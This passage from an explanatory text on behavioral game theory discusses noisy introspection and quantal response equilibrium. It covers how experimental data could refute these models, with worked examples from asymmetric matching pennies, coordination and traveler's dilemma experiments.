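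In Column's chain these limits are 20/20 = 1, 80/80 = 1, 20/320 = 1/16 and 80/1,280 = 1/16. Their product is 1/256, so after four responses the starting belief can shift the prediction by at most about 0.4 of a percentage point. A fifth response reduces this maximum by a further factor of 256. In any finite game, each limit is a constant divided by µ, where the constant depends on the payoffs. Since µ grows without bound, the limits fall towards zero, and so does their product.

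The same argument shows that the limit exists. Adding one more response at the deep end of a chain only changes the innermost belief, which matters less and less as the chain grows. Successive predictions therefore get closer together and settle on a single value. *A Model of Noisy Introspection* (2004) contains a proof that the process converges to a unique outcome. In the running example, going to the limit changes Column's probability of Right from 78.1 to 78.0 percent and leaves Row's probability of Top at 99.6 percent.

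### One prediction in games with several equilibria

This argument holds for any number of Nash equilibria. In the first coordination game from the last section, high effort pays 100h − 40 cents more than low effort if the other player chooses high effort with probability h. At µ = 10, that game has three logit equilibria, and selecting one requires an additional rule, such as following the principal branch.

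Noisy introspection with µ = 10 and t = 4 gives a single prediction, that players choose high effort 85 percent of the time and expect the other player to do so 57 percent of the time. If each unit of effort costs another 20 cents, high effort pays 100h − 60 cents more than low effort, and players choose it only 15 percent of the time. In both versions players favour the option that does better against a random opponent, as on the principal branch, because the other player's choice is nearly random at the deepest level of reasoning.

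### Surprises

In a QRE, each player's beliefs match the other's choice probabilities. Noisy introspection does not require this, and in the running example both players' beliefs are wrong. Row expects Column to play Left 48 percent of the time, but Column plays it 22 percent of the time. Column expects Row to play Top 82 percent of the time, but Row plays it nearly always. Goeree and Holt call these mismatches surprises.

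The surprises affect what the players earn. Row expects an average of about 173 cents and gets about 101, because Column plays Right much more often than Row expects. Column expects 67 cents and gets 71. If the two played again, Row would notice how rarely Column plays Left and would have reason to revise its beliefs.

Column's behavior in this example is almost the same as in the logit equilibrium with µ = 20: Column expects Row to play Top 82 percent of the time and plays Right 78 percent of the time. This match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it means the two models differ almost entirely in Row's behavior. In the logit equilibrium, Row does play Top 82 percent of the time, because Row correctly expects Left to be rare. Under noisy introspection, Row has not followed Column's reasoning that far and plays Top 99.6 percent of the time.

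### What the growth factor does

The growth factor t determines how much strategic thinking affects the prediction. The next table keeps µ at 20 cents and changes t.

| Growth factor t | Row plays Top | Column expects Top | Column plays Right | Row expects Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 89.5% | 92% | 84% | 74% |
| 2 | 97.3% | 93% | 85% | 65% |
| 4 | 99.6% | 82% | 78% | 52% |
| 10 | 99.7% | 65% | 64% | 50% |
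| no upper limit | 99.8% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When t is very large, even the first step of thinking about the other player is pure noise. Each player then responds noisily to uniform beliefs, which is the level-1 behavior described above. With a smaller t, Column understands better why Top attracts Row, and Row understands better that Column will try to avoid a match on Top. At t = 1.5, Row anticipates this well enough to play Bottom about one time in ten.

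Row's behavior changes little between t = 4 and t = 10, while Column's probability of Right falls from 78 to 64 percent. Column's choices in this game are therefore more useful than Row's for estimating t.

### When the noise stays constant

If t is 1, the error parameter is the same at every step, and the chain leads to a QRE if it converges. It does converge in an example from Goeree and colleagues, in which two firms each choose a price between 60 and 160. The firm with the lower price sells one unit. The other must match that price and sells 0.8 of a unit. Repeated logit responses, starting from uniform beliefs, produce a price distribution that settles after several rounds and peaks at fairly high prices.

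In the running example with µ = 20, the chain cycles instead. The table shows the logit response after different numbers of steps, starting from uniform play.

| Number of steps | Row plays Top | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 99.8% | 50% |
| 2 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 3 | 48% | 88% |
| 4 | 48% | 48% |
| 5 | 99.8% | 48% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Step 6 repeats step 2, and the slopes of the two response functions at the equilibrium explain why. A small rise in the probability of Left raises Row's probability of Top by about 2.4 times as much (320/20 × 0.818 × 0.182). A small rise in the probability of Top lowers Column's probability of Left by about 0.68 times as much (80/20 × 0.219 × 0.781). The slope of the combined response is the product, about −1.6, and because this is larger than 1 in absolute value, even a chain that starts very close to the equilibrium moves away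 from it. If Row's imagined probability of Top is one percentage point above its equilibrium value, it is 1.6 points below two steps later, then about 2.7 points above two steps after that, and so on until the chain settles into the cycle in the table.

At µ = 40 the combined slope is about −0.47, so deviations roughly halve every two steps and the chain converges. The chain stops cycling and starts converging once µ rises above about 26 cents. Compte (2023), in *Endogenous Barriers to Learning*, finds that greater accuracy also makes repeated logit responses unstable in some other games. He proposes raising accuracy from its lowest level only while the process remains stable, and using the equilibrium at that point as the prediction.

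In *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory*, Zhuang, Di and Wu (2014) use the same kind of process to separate stable QREs, where repeated responses can settle, from unstable ones. In a preliminary comparison with published experiments, they found that the stable equilibria predicted behavior better in certain games. The coordination game has both kinds at µ = 10. Its equilibrium with a probability of high effort of about 33 percent is unstable. A constant-noise chain that starts above that probability ends at 99.7 percent, and one that starts below it ends at 2 percent, so the starting belief decides the outcome. When noise grows with each step, the starting belief has no effect.

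### Other models as special cases

Several models from the last two sections correspond to particular sequences of error parameters. The table gives each one's prediction for the running example.

| Error parameters, starting with the player's own choice | Model | Row plays Top | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, then infinite | Noisy response to uniform beliefs | 99.8% | 50% |
| 0, 0, then infinite | Level 2, with a random level 0 | 100% | 100% |
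| 20, 20, then infinite | Noisy level 2 | 99.8% | 88% |
| 20, 80, 320, … | Noisy introspection with t = 4 | 99.6% | 78% |
| 20 at every step | QRE, if the chain converges | cycles (QRE: 82%) | cycles (QRE: 78%) |
| 0 at every step | Nash equilibrium, if the chain converges | cycles (Nash: 50%) | cycles (Nash: 87.5%) |

Noisy introspection reproduces level k, for any k, when the first k error parameters are zero and the rest are infinite. This covers only level-k models in which level 0 chooses at random. In some applications, level 0 instead follows another rule, such as picking the most eye-catching option.

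The last two sequences never increase, so they break the rule that noise must grow without limit. Without that rule, convergence and uniqueness are no longer guaranteed. Goeree, Louis and Zhang therefore describe QRE and Nash equilibrium as only "potentially" included in the model.

In Stahl and Wilson's 1994 version of level-k reasoning, which Wright and Leyton-Brown call quantal level-k, a level-2 player makes a logit response to an imagined level-1 player, who makes a logit response to uniform play. The level-2 player may be wrong about how precise level-1 players are, so the two responses can have different error parameters. If the imagined response is at least as noisy as the level-2 player's own, this model is also a noisy introspection chain, one that stops after two steps.

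### Players who think to different depths

The two-parameter model gives every player in the same role the same choice probabilities, whereas level-k models explain different choices by different depths of reasoning. Goeree, Louis and Zhang combined the two ideas in a model where all players share one error parameter µ but differ in the number of steps they take before the noise becomes infinite. A type-0 player chooses uniformly, type 1 responds noisily to type 0, type 2 responds noisily to the noisy play of type 1, and so on. The researchers estimated µ and the share of each type from one version of the 11–20 money-request game, and used the estimates to predict choices in other versions.

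In the running example with µ = 20, the table of constant-noise responses also gives the choices of these types, since each type's number is its number of steps. Suppose the population is split equally among types 1, 2 and 3. On average, Row players choose Top 82 percent of the time and Column players choose Right 75 percent of the time. These averages are close to the logit equilibrium's 82 and 78 percent, although no type of Row player chooses Top near 82 percent of the time and no type's beliefs are correct. A researcher needs several choices by the same people, or several games, to distinguish such a population from one in equilibrium.

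Unlike ordinary level-k players, these types expect others to make mistakes. Goeree, Louis and Zhang call this common knowledge of noise. It changes how often a type-3 Row plays Top, even with the noise in Row's own choice fixed at µ = 20. If Row thinks that a level-2 Column never errs, Row expects Right for certain, so Bottom is worth 40 cents more than Top and Row plays Top only 12 percent of the time. If Row instead expects Column to err with the same µ, Row thinks Column has a 12 percent chance of playing Left. Top and Bottom are equally good when that chance is one in eight, so Row is nearly indifferent and plays Top 48 percent of the time.

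Other researchers had already let players anticipate errors in this way. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) mentions two level-k models, by Stahl and Wilson in 1994 and by Ho and coauthors in 1998, in which higher-level players respond to the noisy choices of lower-level players.

### Introspection without noise

Game theorists tried to model introspection long before adding noise to it. Rationalizability, described in the first section, is one such attempt, and Goeree, Louis and Zhang note that replacing its best responses with logit responses produces noisy introspection. Rationalizability often allows many strategies, including all four in the running example, while noisy introspection always gives one prediction.

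John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten proposed another method, the tracing procedure, in their 1988 book *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*. Players start with a common prior about how each of them will play, and at first each best responds to that prior alone. The procedure then gradually shifts weight from the prior to what the others would actually do. It follows the resulting equilibria until the prior has no weight, ending at a Nash equilibrium of the original game.

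In the running example, take a uniform prior and let s be the weight on actual play. As soon as s is above zero, Column sees that Row favours Top and plays Right. Row now believes that Left has a probability of (1 − s)/2, and keeps playing Top until this falls to one eighth, at s = 3/4. Row's probability of Top then drops from 1 to 1/2, so the prediction no longer reflects Row's attraction to the 320 cents. As s rises from 3/4 to 1, Column's probability of Left rises from zero to one eighth, which completes the Nash equilibrium.

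Noisy introspection stops the same kind of thinking before it finishes, so the attraction remains. Anyone using the tracing procedure also has to justify the prior it starts from, because in the coordination game a uniform prior leads to high effort, but a prior that gives high effort less than a 40 percent chance leads to low effort. Under noisy introspection, the user has to justify only the error parameters.

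### Is the rising noise simply assumed?

Goeree and Holt assume that noise increases with depth of reasoning and do not derive this from anything more basic. The growth factor gives researchers one more parameter to adjust than QRE has, and the general sequence µ₀, µ₁, µ₂ and so on gives them even more freedom.

Their defence is that a theory of finite reasoning has to limit depth somehow, and that any fixed cut-off is arbitrary too. The table of special cases supports this, since a level-2 player's error parameter is zero for two steps and infinite from the third step on, which is also an increasing sequence. It is hard to see why a player who gets the second step exactly right should understand nothing about the third. A cut-off also doesn't necessarily reduce the number of parameters. In the forms that Wright and Leyton-Brown compare, noisy introspection has two parameters, the level-k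 model has four and quantal level-k has five, because the last two also need the share of players at each level.

The defence is weaker against models in which the reasoning determines its own stopping point. Goeree and colleagues describe one such model, by Cabrera, Capra and Gómez (2007). Each player draws a guess about the other's decision from a logit distribution and treats it as certain. The player then works out, again with noise, their own response and the other's response to that, and stops when the chain returns to the initial guess. Larbi Alaoui and Antonio Penta let players weigh the benefit of another step of reasoning against its mental cost. However, Evans and Prokopenko (2021) observe in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* that somebody still has to specify or estimate that cost, so this moves the free parameter without removing it.

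Evans and Prokopenko offer a reason for the noise to rise. In their Quantal Hierarchy model, processing information uses mental resources, which are limited and shrink with each step of reasoning. Because processing uses these resources, the player follows a logit-type choice rule at each step. The precision at step k is βγᵏ, where β is the starting precision and γ lies between 0 and 1. Precision therefore falls geometrically, as in Goeree and Holt's formula, with γ in place of 1/t. But Evans and Prokopenko assume this geometric decline rather than derive it from the limits on processing.

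Their evidence is more helpful than the derivation. They fitted their model and four others to part of the data from four classes of games and tested them on the rest, which penalizes parameters that only fit chance patterns. The Quantal Hierarchy model had a better average rank than QRE in market-entry, centipede and bargaining games, but a worse one in guessing games. This suggests that a parameter for declining precision can improve predictions. The support for Goeree and Holt is indirect, because noisy introspection combines the steps differently and was not among the models tested.

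Papers also disagree about what the growth factor means. *M Equilibrium* (2018) says that noisy introspection rests on the difficulty of forming beliefs about beliefs, and distinguishes it from models in which players consider others less sophisticated. Evans and Prokopenko instead interpret their own parameter as a player's view that others have less processing ability. The formula is consistent with both interpretations. In the running example, Column's µ₁ of 80 may mean that Column finds it hard to imagine Row's choice, or that Column thinks Row is four times as noisy as Column is. In either case, Column believes Row will choose Top with 82 percent probability, and Column chooses Right with 78 percent probability. Some later experiments estimate separate error rates for a player's own choices and for the choices the player expects of others.

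How much the assumption matters depends on t. With t = 4 in the running example, replacing every error parameter after the second with infinity changes Row's probability of Top from 99.6 to 99.8 percent and Column's probability of Right from 78.0 to 78.1 percent. The later parameters therefore have almost no effect at this growth factor, and the model amounts to a noisy response to a much noisier response to random play. Its results here depend mainly on the assumption that people predict others' choices less precisely than they make their own. At t = 1.5, the same replacement changes Row's probability of Top from 89.5 to 99.8 percent, so exactly how noise rises at deeper steps matters a good deal.

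## What data could refute these models

Researchers usually judge these models by how closely they fit the observed choices, but a close fit is evidence for a model only if other data would have fitted badly. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can't fit badly in a single game in its most general form, which allows the disturbances to have any joint distribution with a mean of zero. In a finite game with simultaneous moves, any choice frequencies that give every option a positive probability are a QRE for some such distribution.

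### Fitting absurd data

Suppose Row players in the asymmetric matching pennies game chose Top 10 percent of the time and Column players chose Left 90 percent of the time. Row's behavior would be very strange, because Top pays 248 cents more than Bottom on average when Column chooses Left this often.

The following disturbances make these choice frequencies a QRE. Top has no disturbance. Bottom's disturbance is +300 cents with probability 0.9 and −2,700 cents with probability 0.1, so it averages zero. Row picks Bottom whenever the disturbance is +300, which exceeds Top's payoff advantage of 248 cents, so Row plays Bottom 90 percent of the time. For Column, Left pays 32 cents more than Right. If Right's disturbance is +90 cents one time in ten and −10 cents otherwise, Column picks Right one time in ten. Each player is responding to the other's actual frequencies, as a QRE requires. The formal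 definition requires continuous disturbances, but narrow bell curves around these values work too. Requiring disturbances to average zero doesn't rule this out, because a rare, huge negative disturbance can balance a frequent positive one.

These disturbances are independent across options but have different distributions. Haile and colleagues show that requiring identical distributions but not independence does not help either. Suppose Top's disturbance is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1,500 and 1,500 cents. Bottom's disturbance is 300 cents higher, except that any amount past 1,500 is counted up from −1,500 instead. Both disturbances then have the same distribution, but Bottom's is higher nine times out of ten, and Row again plays Bottom 90 percent of the time.

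The two restrictions together do rule out these data. If two disturbances are independent and have the same distribution, neither is more likely to be the larger, so Row must choose the better option at least half the time. A weaker condition, exchangeability, is also enough. It requires the joint distribution of the disturbances to stay the same when the options are swapped, but still allows the disturbances to be correlated.

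The logit form restricts behavior further, but how much depends on the game. In the running example, if both players have the same µ, the possible frequencies lie on a curve. Haile and colleagues contrast this with a game from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1995 paper in which each player has three options, one of them very unattractive. Once the noise is low enough that players almost never choose that option, the logit equilibria include practically every split between the other two in which the better one gets at least half, so a good logit fit in that game is weak evidence for the logit form.

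Disturbances that differ between options are sometimes plausible. In an example from Goeree and colleagues, three options are worth 1, 2 and 3, and the disturbance has a variance of 10 for the worst option and 0.01 for the other two. The worst option is then chosen about a quarter of the time, and the middle one almost never. *Statistical Equilibrium of Optimistic Beliefs* (2025) drops the assumption of independent and identical disturbances, on the grounds that it can lead to predictions far from observed behavior. Dropping it improves the fit, but by Haile and colleagues' theorem, the better fit is not itself evidence for QRE unless other restrictions replace the assumption.

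### Four axioms in place of a formula

Goeree and colleagues replied to an early version of the theorem by restricting the response functions directly. Write Pⱼ(π) for the probability that a player chooses option j when the options have expected payoffs π = (π₁, π₂, …). A regular QRE is an equilibrium in which every player's response function satisfies four axioms:

- Interiority: every option has a positive probability, Pⱼ(π) > 0.
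- Continuity: Pⱼ(π) is a continuous and differentiable function of π.
- Responsiveness: raising an option's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, makes the player choose it more often, ∂Pⱼ/∂πⱼ > 0.
- Monotonicity: the player chooses better options more often than worse ones, so πⱼ > πₖ implies Pⱼ(π) > Pₖ(π).

The logit rule satisfies all four, and so does the power rule.

In asymmetric matching pennies, monotonicity alone rules out most combinations of p, the probability of Top, and q, the probability of Left. Row must play Top more than half the time if q is above 1/8, because Top then pays more than Bottom, and less than half the time if q is below 1/8. Column must play Left less than half the time if p is above 1/2, because Right then pays more than Left, and more than half the time if p is below 1/2.

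Suppose p were 1/2 or less. Then q would be at least 1/2, which is above 1/8, so p would have to be more than 1/2, a contradiction. Hence p is above 1/2. It follows that q is below 1/2, and also that q is above 1/8, since otherwise Row would not favour Top. The regular QREs therefore all lie in the region

1/2 < p < 1 and 1/8 < q < 1/2,

which covers 18.75 percent of all combinations of p and q. The Nash equilibrium is at one corner. The absurd data above fall well outside, as would any data in which Row favours Bottom.

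Every point inside the region is a logit equilibrium if each player can have a different error parameter µ. For example, 60 percent Top and 40 percent Left is an equilibrium when µ is about 217 cents for Row and 20 cents for Column. In this game, the logit formula therefore rules out nothing that the axioms allow unless the players share the same µ.

The region changes with the payoffs. If the prize at Top and Left is x cents, 1/8 becomes 40/x. At x = 80 the region shrinks to a single point, where both players choose each option half the time. When x is between 40 and 80, Row must play Top less than half the time and Column must play Left more than half the time. An experiment with the prize above 80 in one treatment and between 40 and 80 in the other can therefore refute regular QRE even if the noise differs completely between the two.

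*S Equilibrium* (Goeree and García-Pola, 2023) reports data that contradict the axioms. In one of its games, both players choose among A, B and C, and each player's payoffs in tokens are as follows.

| | Other plays A | Other plays B | Other plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 80 | 10 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 100 | 40 |

No symmetric regular QRE can have B as the most common choice. If B were more common than A, C would pay more than A, so players would choose C more often than A. C pays more than B whenever C is more common than A, so players would also choose C more often than B. In the experiment, B made up 88 percent of 240 choices, and A and C 6 percent each. The subjects lost very little by this, since B and C both pay about 95 tokens against those frequencies, but regular QRE requires players to choose equally good options equally often.

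### Holding the disturbances fixed across games

Data from a single game cannot test responsiveness, because it concerns how choices change when payoffs change. Testing it requires data from several games and an assumption about how noise varies between them. The usual assumption, called invariance, is that the disturbances have the same distribution in every game. That distribution can still take any form, including the contrived ones above.

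Under invariance, players with two options must choose an option at least as often in the game where its expected payoff advantage over the other is larger. The researcher calculates this advantage from the opponents' observed choice frequencies. For three or more options, Haile and colleagues rank the options by how much their expected payoffs rise from one game to another, with the largest rise first. The combined frequency of any number of options taken from the top of this ranking must not fall from the first game to the second.

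Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, turned a related condition into a statistical test. Let uⱼ and uⱼ′ be the expected payoffs of option j in two games, and let pⱼ and pⱼ′ be its frequencies. Invariance implies

Σⱼ (uⱼ′ − uⱼ)(pⱼ′ − pⱼ) ≥ 0,

so on the whole, choices must shift towards options whose payoffs have risen relative to the others. With more than two games, similar inequalities apply to every cycle that starts at one game, passes through others and returns to the start. The full set of conditions is called cyclic monotonicity.

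In the test, 96 students played versions of a card-matching game with three options. Only Row's payoffs differed between the four versions. The published frequencies imply the following expected payoffs for Row in two of them.

| Row's option | Game 3: expected payoff | Game 3: frequency | Game 4: expected payoff | Game 4: frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.3 | 34% | 17.8 | 47% |
| 2 | 20.0 | 46% | 19.7 | 22% |
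| Joker | 18.4 | 20% | 17.3 | 31% |

From Game 3 to Game 4, the payoff of option 1 fell the most, but its frequency rose by 13 percentage points. The frequency of option 2 fell by 24 points, although its payoff hardly changed. The sum in the inequality is about −0.39, when it should be zero or more. Across all subjects and games, the test statistic was 68, above the critical value of 30. All the violations came from Row.

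In Game 4, option 1 is Row's best choice against an opponent who picks at random, averaging 20 while the others average 16.7. Much of that advantage depends on Column playing 2, which Column did only 15 percent of the time. Row players apparently responded to their own payoffs without fully allowing for Column's reaction, an own-payoff effect too strong for QRE to explain.

When Melo and colleagues tested each subject separately, they rejected the hypothesis for only 29 of the 96 at the 5 percent level. They take this as a sign that people differ. But each subject made only about 40 choices, and the simulations that showed the test to be powerful used at least 1,000, so the test may have missed many violations. Differences in noise alone also can't easily explain the pooled result. Golman (2011), in *Quantal Response Equilibria with Heterogeneous Agents*, shows that a single representative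 player can stand in for a mixed population, although this player's disturbances are rarely independent and identically distributed. Cyclic monotonicity allows such disturbances, so the pooled data should pass if everyone responds to the same expected payoffs and the same mix of people plays every game. In this experiment the mix varied, because subjects in two of the three sessions played only two of the games.

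The test also assumes that subjects are risk-neutral, but allowing for various degrees of risk aversion did not change the pooled result. The assumption that noise is invariant may be harder to defend, since noise may well grow with the stakes.

Haile and colleagues propose another test, which removes options from a game and leaves the payoffs and everything else the same. If a player picks an option 90 percent of the time when the only alternative is X, and 90 percent when the only alternative is Y, the player must pick it at least 80 percent of the time when both are available, because each alternative beats it at most 10 percent of the time. Opponents may also react to the missing option, so the test suits games in which only one player's payoffs depend on what others do, or in which the player with the varying options moves first and the other sees the move.

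Most tests of this kind apply to games with a fixed list of options and known payoffs. *Quantal Response Equilibrium with a Continuum of Types* (Friedman and Gonçalves, 2023) extends them to two-option games where players' private information can take a continuous range of values.

### Predicting a region instead of a point

Regular QRE rules out a lot in the running example, but it still allows Row to be extremely noisy while Column is very precise. Friedman and Mauersberger add three symmetry axioms: players with the same number of options share a response function, adding a constant to all payoffs doesn't change choice probabilities, and the names of the options don't matter. These axioms are reasonable when an experimenter assigns people to roles at random.

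For games with two options per player, Friedman and Mauersberger prove that the additional axioms amount to one condition: the player with the larger payoff difference between the two options must also be further from an even split. In the running example, Row's payoff difference is 320q − 40 cents and Column's is 80p − 40, so Row's is larger when p is less than 4q. Row is further from an even split when p is greater than 1 − q. Either both inequalities must hold or neither. This excludes 60 percent Top and 40 percent Left, where Row's payoff difference is 88 cents and Column's is only 8, but both players are equally far from an even split.

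The condition reduces the allowed share of combinations from 18.75 to about 11.4 percent. The remaining combinations form two areas that touch at a single point, 80 percent Top and 20 percent Left. The path of logit equilibria has to go through that point, and does so at µ = 17.3 cents. When Friedman and Mauersberger applied the model to two earlier sets of matching pennies experiments, it did nearly as well as regular QRE despite its narrower predictions. But the model can't accommodate a game that is harder to understand in one role than in the other.

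Goeree and Louis's M equilibrium instead relaxes the assumption about beliefs. Players must choose options with higher expected payoffs more often, as in regular QRE, but their beliefs may be wrong as long as those beliefs rank the options in the same order as correct beliefs would. In the running example, Row may believe that Left has any probability above 12.5 percent, and Column may believe that Top has any probability above 50 percent. M equilibrium allows the same choices as regular QRE. It has no parameters to estimate, and *M Equilibrium* proves that each set of equilibrium choices covers at most a quarter of all combinations in a two-by-two game and 1/36 in a three-by-three game.

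M equilibrium doesn't predict how often players choose the better option. In an experiment with five versions of asymmetric matching pennies, choice frequencies differed substantially between versions, although Nash equilibrium, QRE and level-k each predicted no change. The results are consistent with M equilibrium, but it doesn't predict the differences either. Goeree and García-Pola point out that if one option pays $10 and the other nothing, M equilibrium allows players to choose the $10 only 51 percent of the time. Its predictions can also be too narrow. They describe a game with three options in which both M equilibrium and regular QRE predict that players choose each option exactly a third of the time, but the actual frequencies were 14, 38 and 48 percent.

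Their own proposal, S equilibrium, requires only that players correctly believe which option is best and choose each worse option less than ε times as often as their most common choice, where ε is between 0 and 1. A smaller ε gives a smaller predicted region. With ε = 1/2 in the running example, Row plays Top more than two thirds of the time, and Column plays Left between an eighth and a third of the time.

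| Model | Top | Left | Share of all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| QRE, unrestricted disturbances | anything above 0 and below 100% | anything above 0 and below 100% | 100% |
| Regular QRE and M equilibrium | above 50% | 12.5% to 50% | 18.75% |
| QRE with symmetry | as above, with the condition on stakes | as above, with the condition on stakes | 11.4% |
| S equilibrium, ε = 1/2 | above 66.7% | 12.5% to 33.3% | 6.9% |
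| Logit equilibrium, common µ | a curve | a curve | 0% |

In thirteen games with 141 subjects, Goeree and García-Pola found that the regions predicted by S equilibrium contained 58 percent of the average choices they tested and covered 5 percent of the possibilities. The regions predicted by regular QRE contained 59 percent but covered 21 percent. The comparison somewhat favours S equilibrium, because they chose ε to suit these data and picked several of the games to expose weaknesses in QRE and level-k. S equilibrium also drops the idea that mistakes are rarer when they lose more payoff, since it does not rank the worse options.

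### What noisy introspection can and cannot fit

Noisy introspection always uses the logit rule, so its flexibility comes from the sequence of error parameters. If the parameters can form any sequence that rises without limit, the model can fit the absurd data too, as the following chain shows.

| Step | Error parameter | Row plays Top | Column plays Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and deeper | infinite | 50% | 50% |
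| 3 | 26 | 99% | 50% |
| 2 | 16 | 99.9% | 8% |
| 1 | 15.5 | 28% | 7% |
| 0 (the actual choice) | 8 | 10% | 90% |

Row plays Bottom because Row expects Column to play Left only 7 percent of the time, and Column plays Left because Column expects Row to play Top only 28 percent of the time. Regular QRE excludes this outcome because Row's belief is so wrong. Noisy introspection doesn't limit how wrong beliefs can be, so its unrestricted version is harder to refute than regular QRE in this game. Asking players what they expect would be a further check.

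Some data would refute noisy introspection whatever the sequence. If an option pays more than the alternative regardless of what the other player does, the model predicts that players choose it more than half the time. And because players at the deepest steps choose at random, options that are all equally good against a random opponent remain equally likely at every step. Every sequence therefore predicts an even split in symmetric matching pennies, and one third for each option in the game with frequencies of 14, 38 and 48 percent.

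Noisy introspection also cannot explain the game in which 88 percent chose B. Against a random opponent, B and C are equally good and A is worse, so the first response in the chain makes C more common than A. From then on, C has a higher expected payoff than B, so no chain can make B more common than C. However, these results are not a fair test of the model, because the subjects played fifteen rounds and saw their opponents' choices after each one, while noisy introspection is meant for people without such experience.

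In the running example, the version with only µ and t still has two parameters to fit two frequencies, so one such game hardly tests it. Fixing t alone isn't enough either. With t = 4 and µ = 0.3 cents, the early steps contain almost no error, and the model predicts Bottom and Left practically every time. Researchers can rule out such a small µ only with data from other games, where it would imply that people almost never make mistakes, even cheap ones.

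Keeping both parameters fixed across games makes noisy introspection much easier to refute and can distinguish it from QRE. With µ = 20 and t = 4, noisy introspection predicts 99.6 percent Top and 78 percent Right. Friedman and Mauersberger's symmetry condition rules out this pair of percentages, because Column has more at stake but Row is more decisive. But a logit equilibrium with separate error parameters, about 5 cents for Row and 31 for Column, matches both percentages exactly. If the prize is reduced from 320 to 160 cents and all the parameters stay the same, noisy introspection predicts 87 percent Top and 62 percent Right, while the logit equilibrium predicts 83 percent Top and 70 percent Right. Around 300 independent choices by Column players would usually be enough to tell 62 percent from 70.

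## Experiments with games played many times

The fairest test of QRE's assumption that players hold correct beliefs is to have subjects play the same game with random partners for dozens of rounds and show them after each round what their partner did. If QRE's predictions still fail after 50 or 200 rounds, inexperience is a poor explanation.

### Four older experiments

When McKelvey and Palfrey introduced QRE, they fitted it to data that other researchers had collected. Three of the experiments used games in which one player wins what the other loses: a three-option game from Bernhardt Lieberman (1960), a four-option game from Barry O'Neill (1987) and a five-option game from Amnon Rapoport and Richard Boebel (1992). The fourth used a set of matching pennies games from Jack Ochs (1995). McKelvey and Palfrey converted the payoffs to 1982 US cents, so a precision λ of 1 always means an error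 parameter µ of one 1982 cent.

In O'Neill's game, Row wins five cents from Column if both choose option 1, or if they choose two different options from 2, 3 and 4. Otherwise Column wins five cents from Row. In the Nash equilibrium, each player chooses option 1 in 40 percent of rounds and each of the other options in 20 percent. Turocy (2016), in *Doing statistical game theory*, gives McKelvey and Palfrey's estimate as λ ≈ 1.3, or µ ≈ 0.77 cents. At that precision, Row chooses option 1 about 36 percent of the time in the logit equilibrium and Column about 43 percent, which is fairly close to the Nash prediction.

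Rapoport and Boebel's game has a similar structure, but the estimate of λ is much lower, at λ ≈ 0.25, or a µ of 4 cents. If one option wins ten percentage points more often than another, the estimates imply that players choose it 3.3 times as often in O'Neill's game but only 1.3 times as often in Rapoport and Boebel's.

Ochs's experiment is the most useful of the four for studying the effects of experience, because McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ separately for successive blocks of rounds. They used the version in which Row's larger prize is four times the smaller one. The converted payoffs, in cents, are as follows.

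| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 1.11, 0 | 0, 1.11 |
| Bottom | 0, 1.11 | 0.28, 0 |

In the Nash equilibrium, Row plays Top half the time and Column plays Left 20 percent of the time. Turocy repeated the estimation with the Gambit software and got the same values of λ.

| Rounds | Top, observed | Left, observed | Estimated λ | Top, fitted | Left, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 61.6% | 38.3% |
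| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 61.0% | 40.5% |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 61.4% | 30.1% |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 50.0% | 20.0% |

If players learn from experience what each option is worth, they should make errors less often and λ should rise. λ does rise over the whole series, from 1.85 to infinity, but the detailed results are much weaker evidence of steady improvement.

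The estimate of λ is lower in the second block than in the first, but this may be chance. Turocy simulated players who follow the logit equilibrium exactly with λ = 1.5 and estimated λ from 100 samples of 50 plays each. Half of the estimates were between 1.05 and 1.88, but the lowest was 0 and the highest was 5.17. Ochs's blocks contain more data than these samples. McKelvey and Palfrey's reported log-likelihood, which Turocy couldn't reproduce, matches 1,280 plays in the first block, or ten per round for each of eight pairs. Subjects chose a mixture of the two options in each round, so one round can count as several plays. If the 1,280 plays were independent, the sampling error would be about a fifth as large as in the simulations. But plays by the same 16 people are not independent, so the actual error is somewhere between that and the error in the simulations.

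The last estimate is the more serious problem. An infinite λ ought to mean that players no longer make mistakes, yet in rounds 49 to 52 both sides favoured the option that paid less. Column chose Left 28.5 percent of the time, so Top paid Row about 0.12 cents more than Bottom, but Row chose Top only 45.5 percent of the time. At that rate, Left paid Column 0.10 cents more than Right, but Column mostly chose Right. In the logit equilibrium, Row plays Top more than half the time at every finite λ above zero, so the estimation moves to the Nash end of the curve, where the fit is closest. Another estimator that Turocy tried puts λ at zero for the same four rounds, which would mean purely random choice. It seems safer to disregard this block, which leaves one fall and one rise in the estimates.

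The model fits better as subjects gain experience. In the first block, Row plays Top nine percentage points less often than the fitted equilibrium predicts, and in the third block both frequencies are within half a point of the prediction. We would expect this if subjects needed time to learn how often others choose each option, but three blocks from 16 people are not much evidence.

### Experience does not always lead to Nash

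A repeated traveler's dilemma experiment, published by Monica Capra, Jacob Goeree, Rosario Gomez and Charles Holt in 1999, shows more clearly whether practice brings people to the Nash equilibrium. Subjects claimed between 80 and 200 cents, and the penalty for the higher claim, R, ranged from 5 to 80 cents. The Nash equilibrium claim is 80 cents at every penalty. The table compares the average claims in the final rounds with the logit equilibrium, using the same µ of 8.5 cents for every penalty.

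| Penalty R (cents) | Nash claim | Average final claim | Logit equilibrium, µ = 8.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 195 | 183 |
| 10 | 80 | 186 | 175 |
| 20 | 80 | 119 | 150 |
| 25 | 80 | 138 | 134 |
| 50 | 80 | 85 | 94 |
| 80 | 80 | 81 | 81 |

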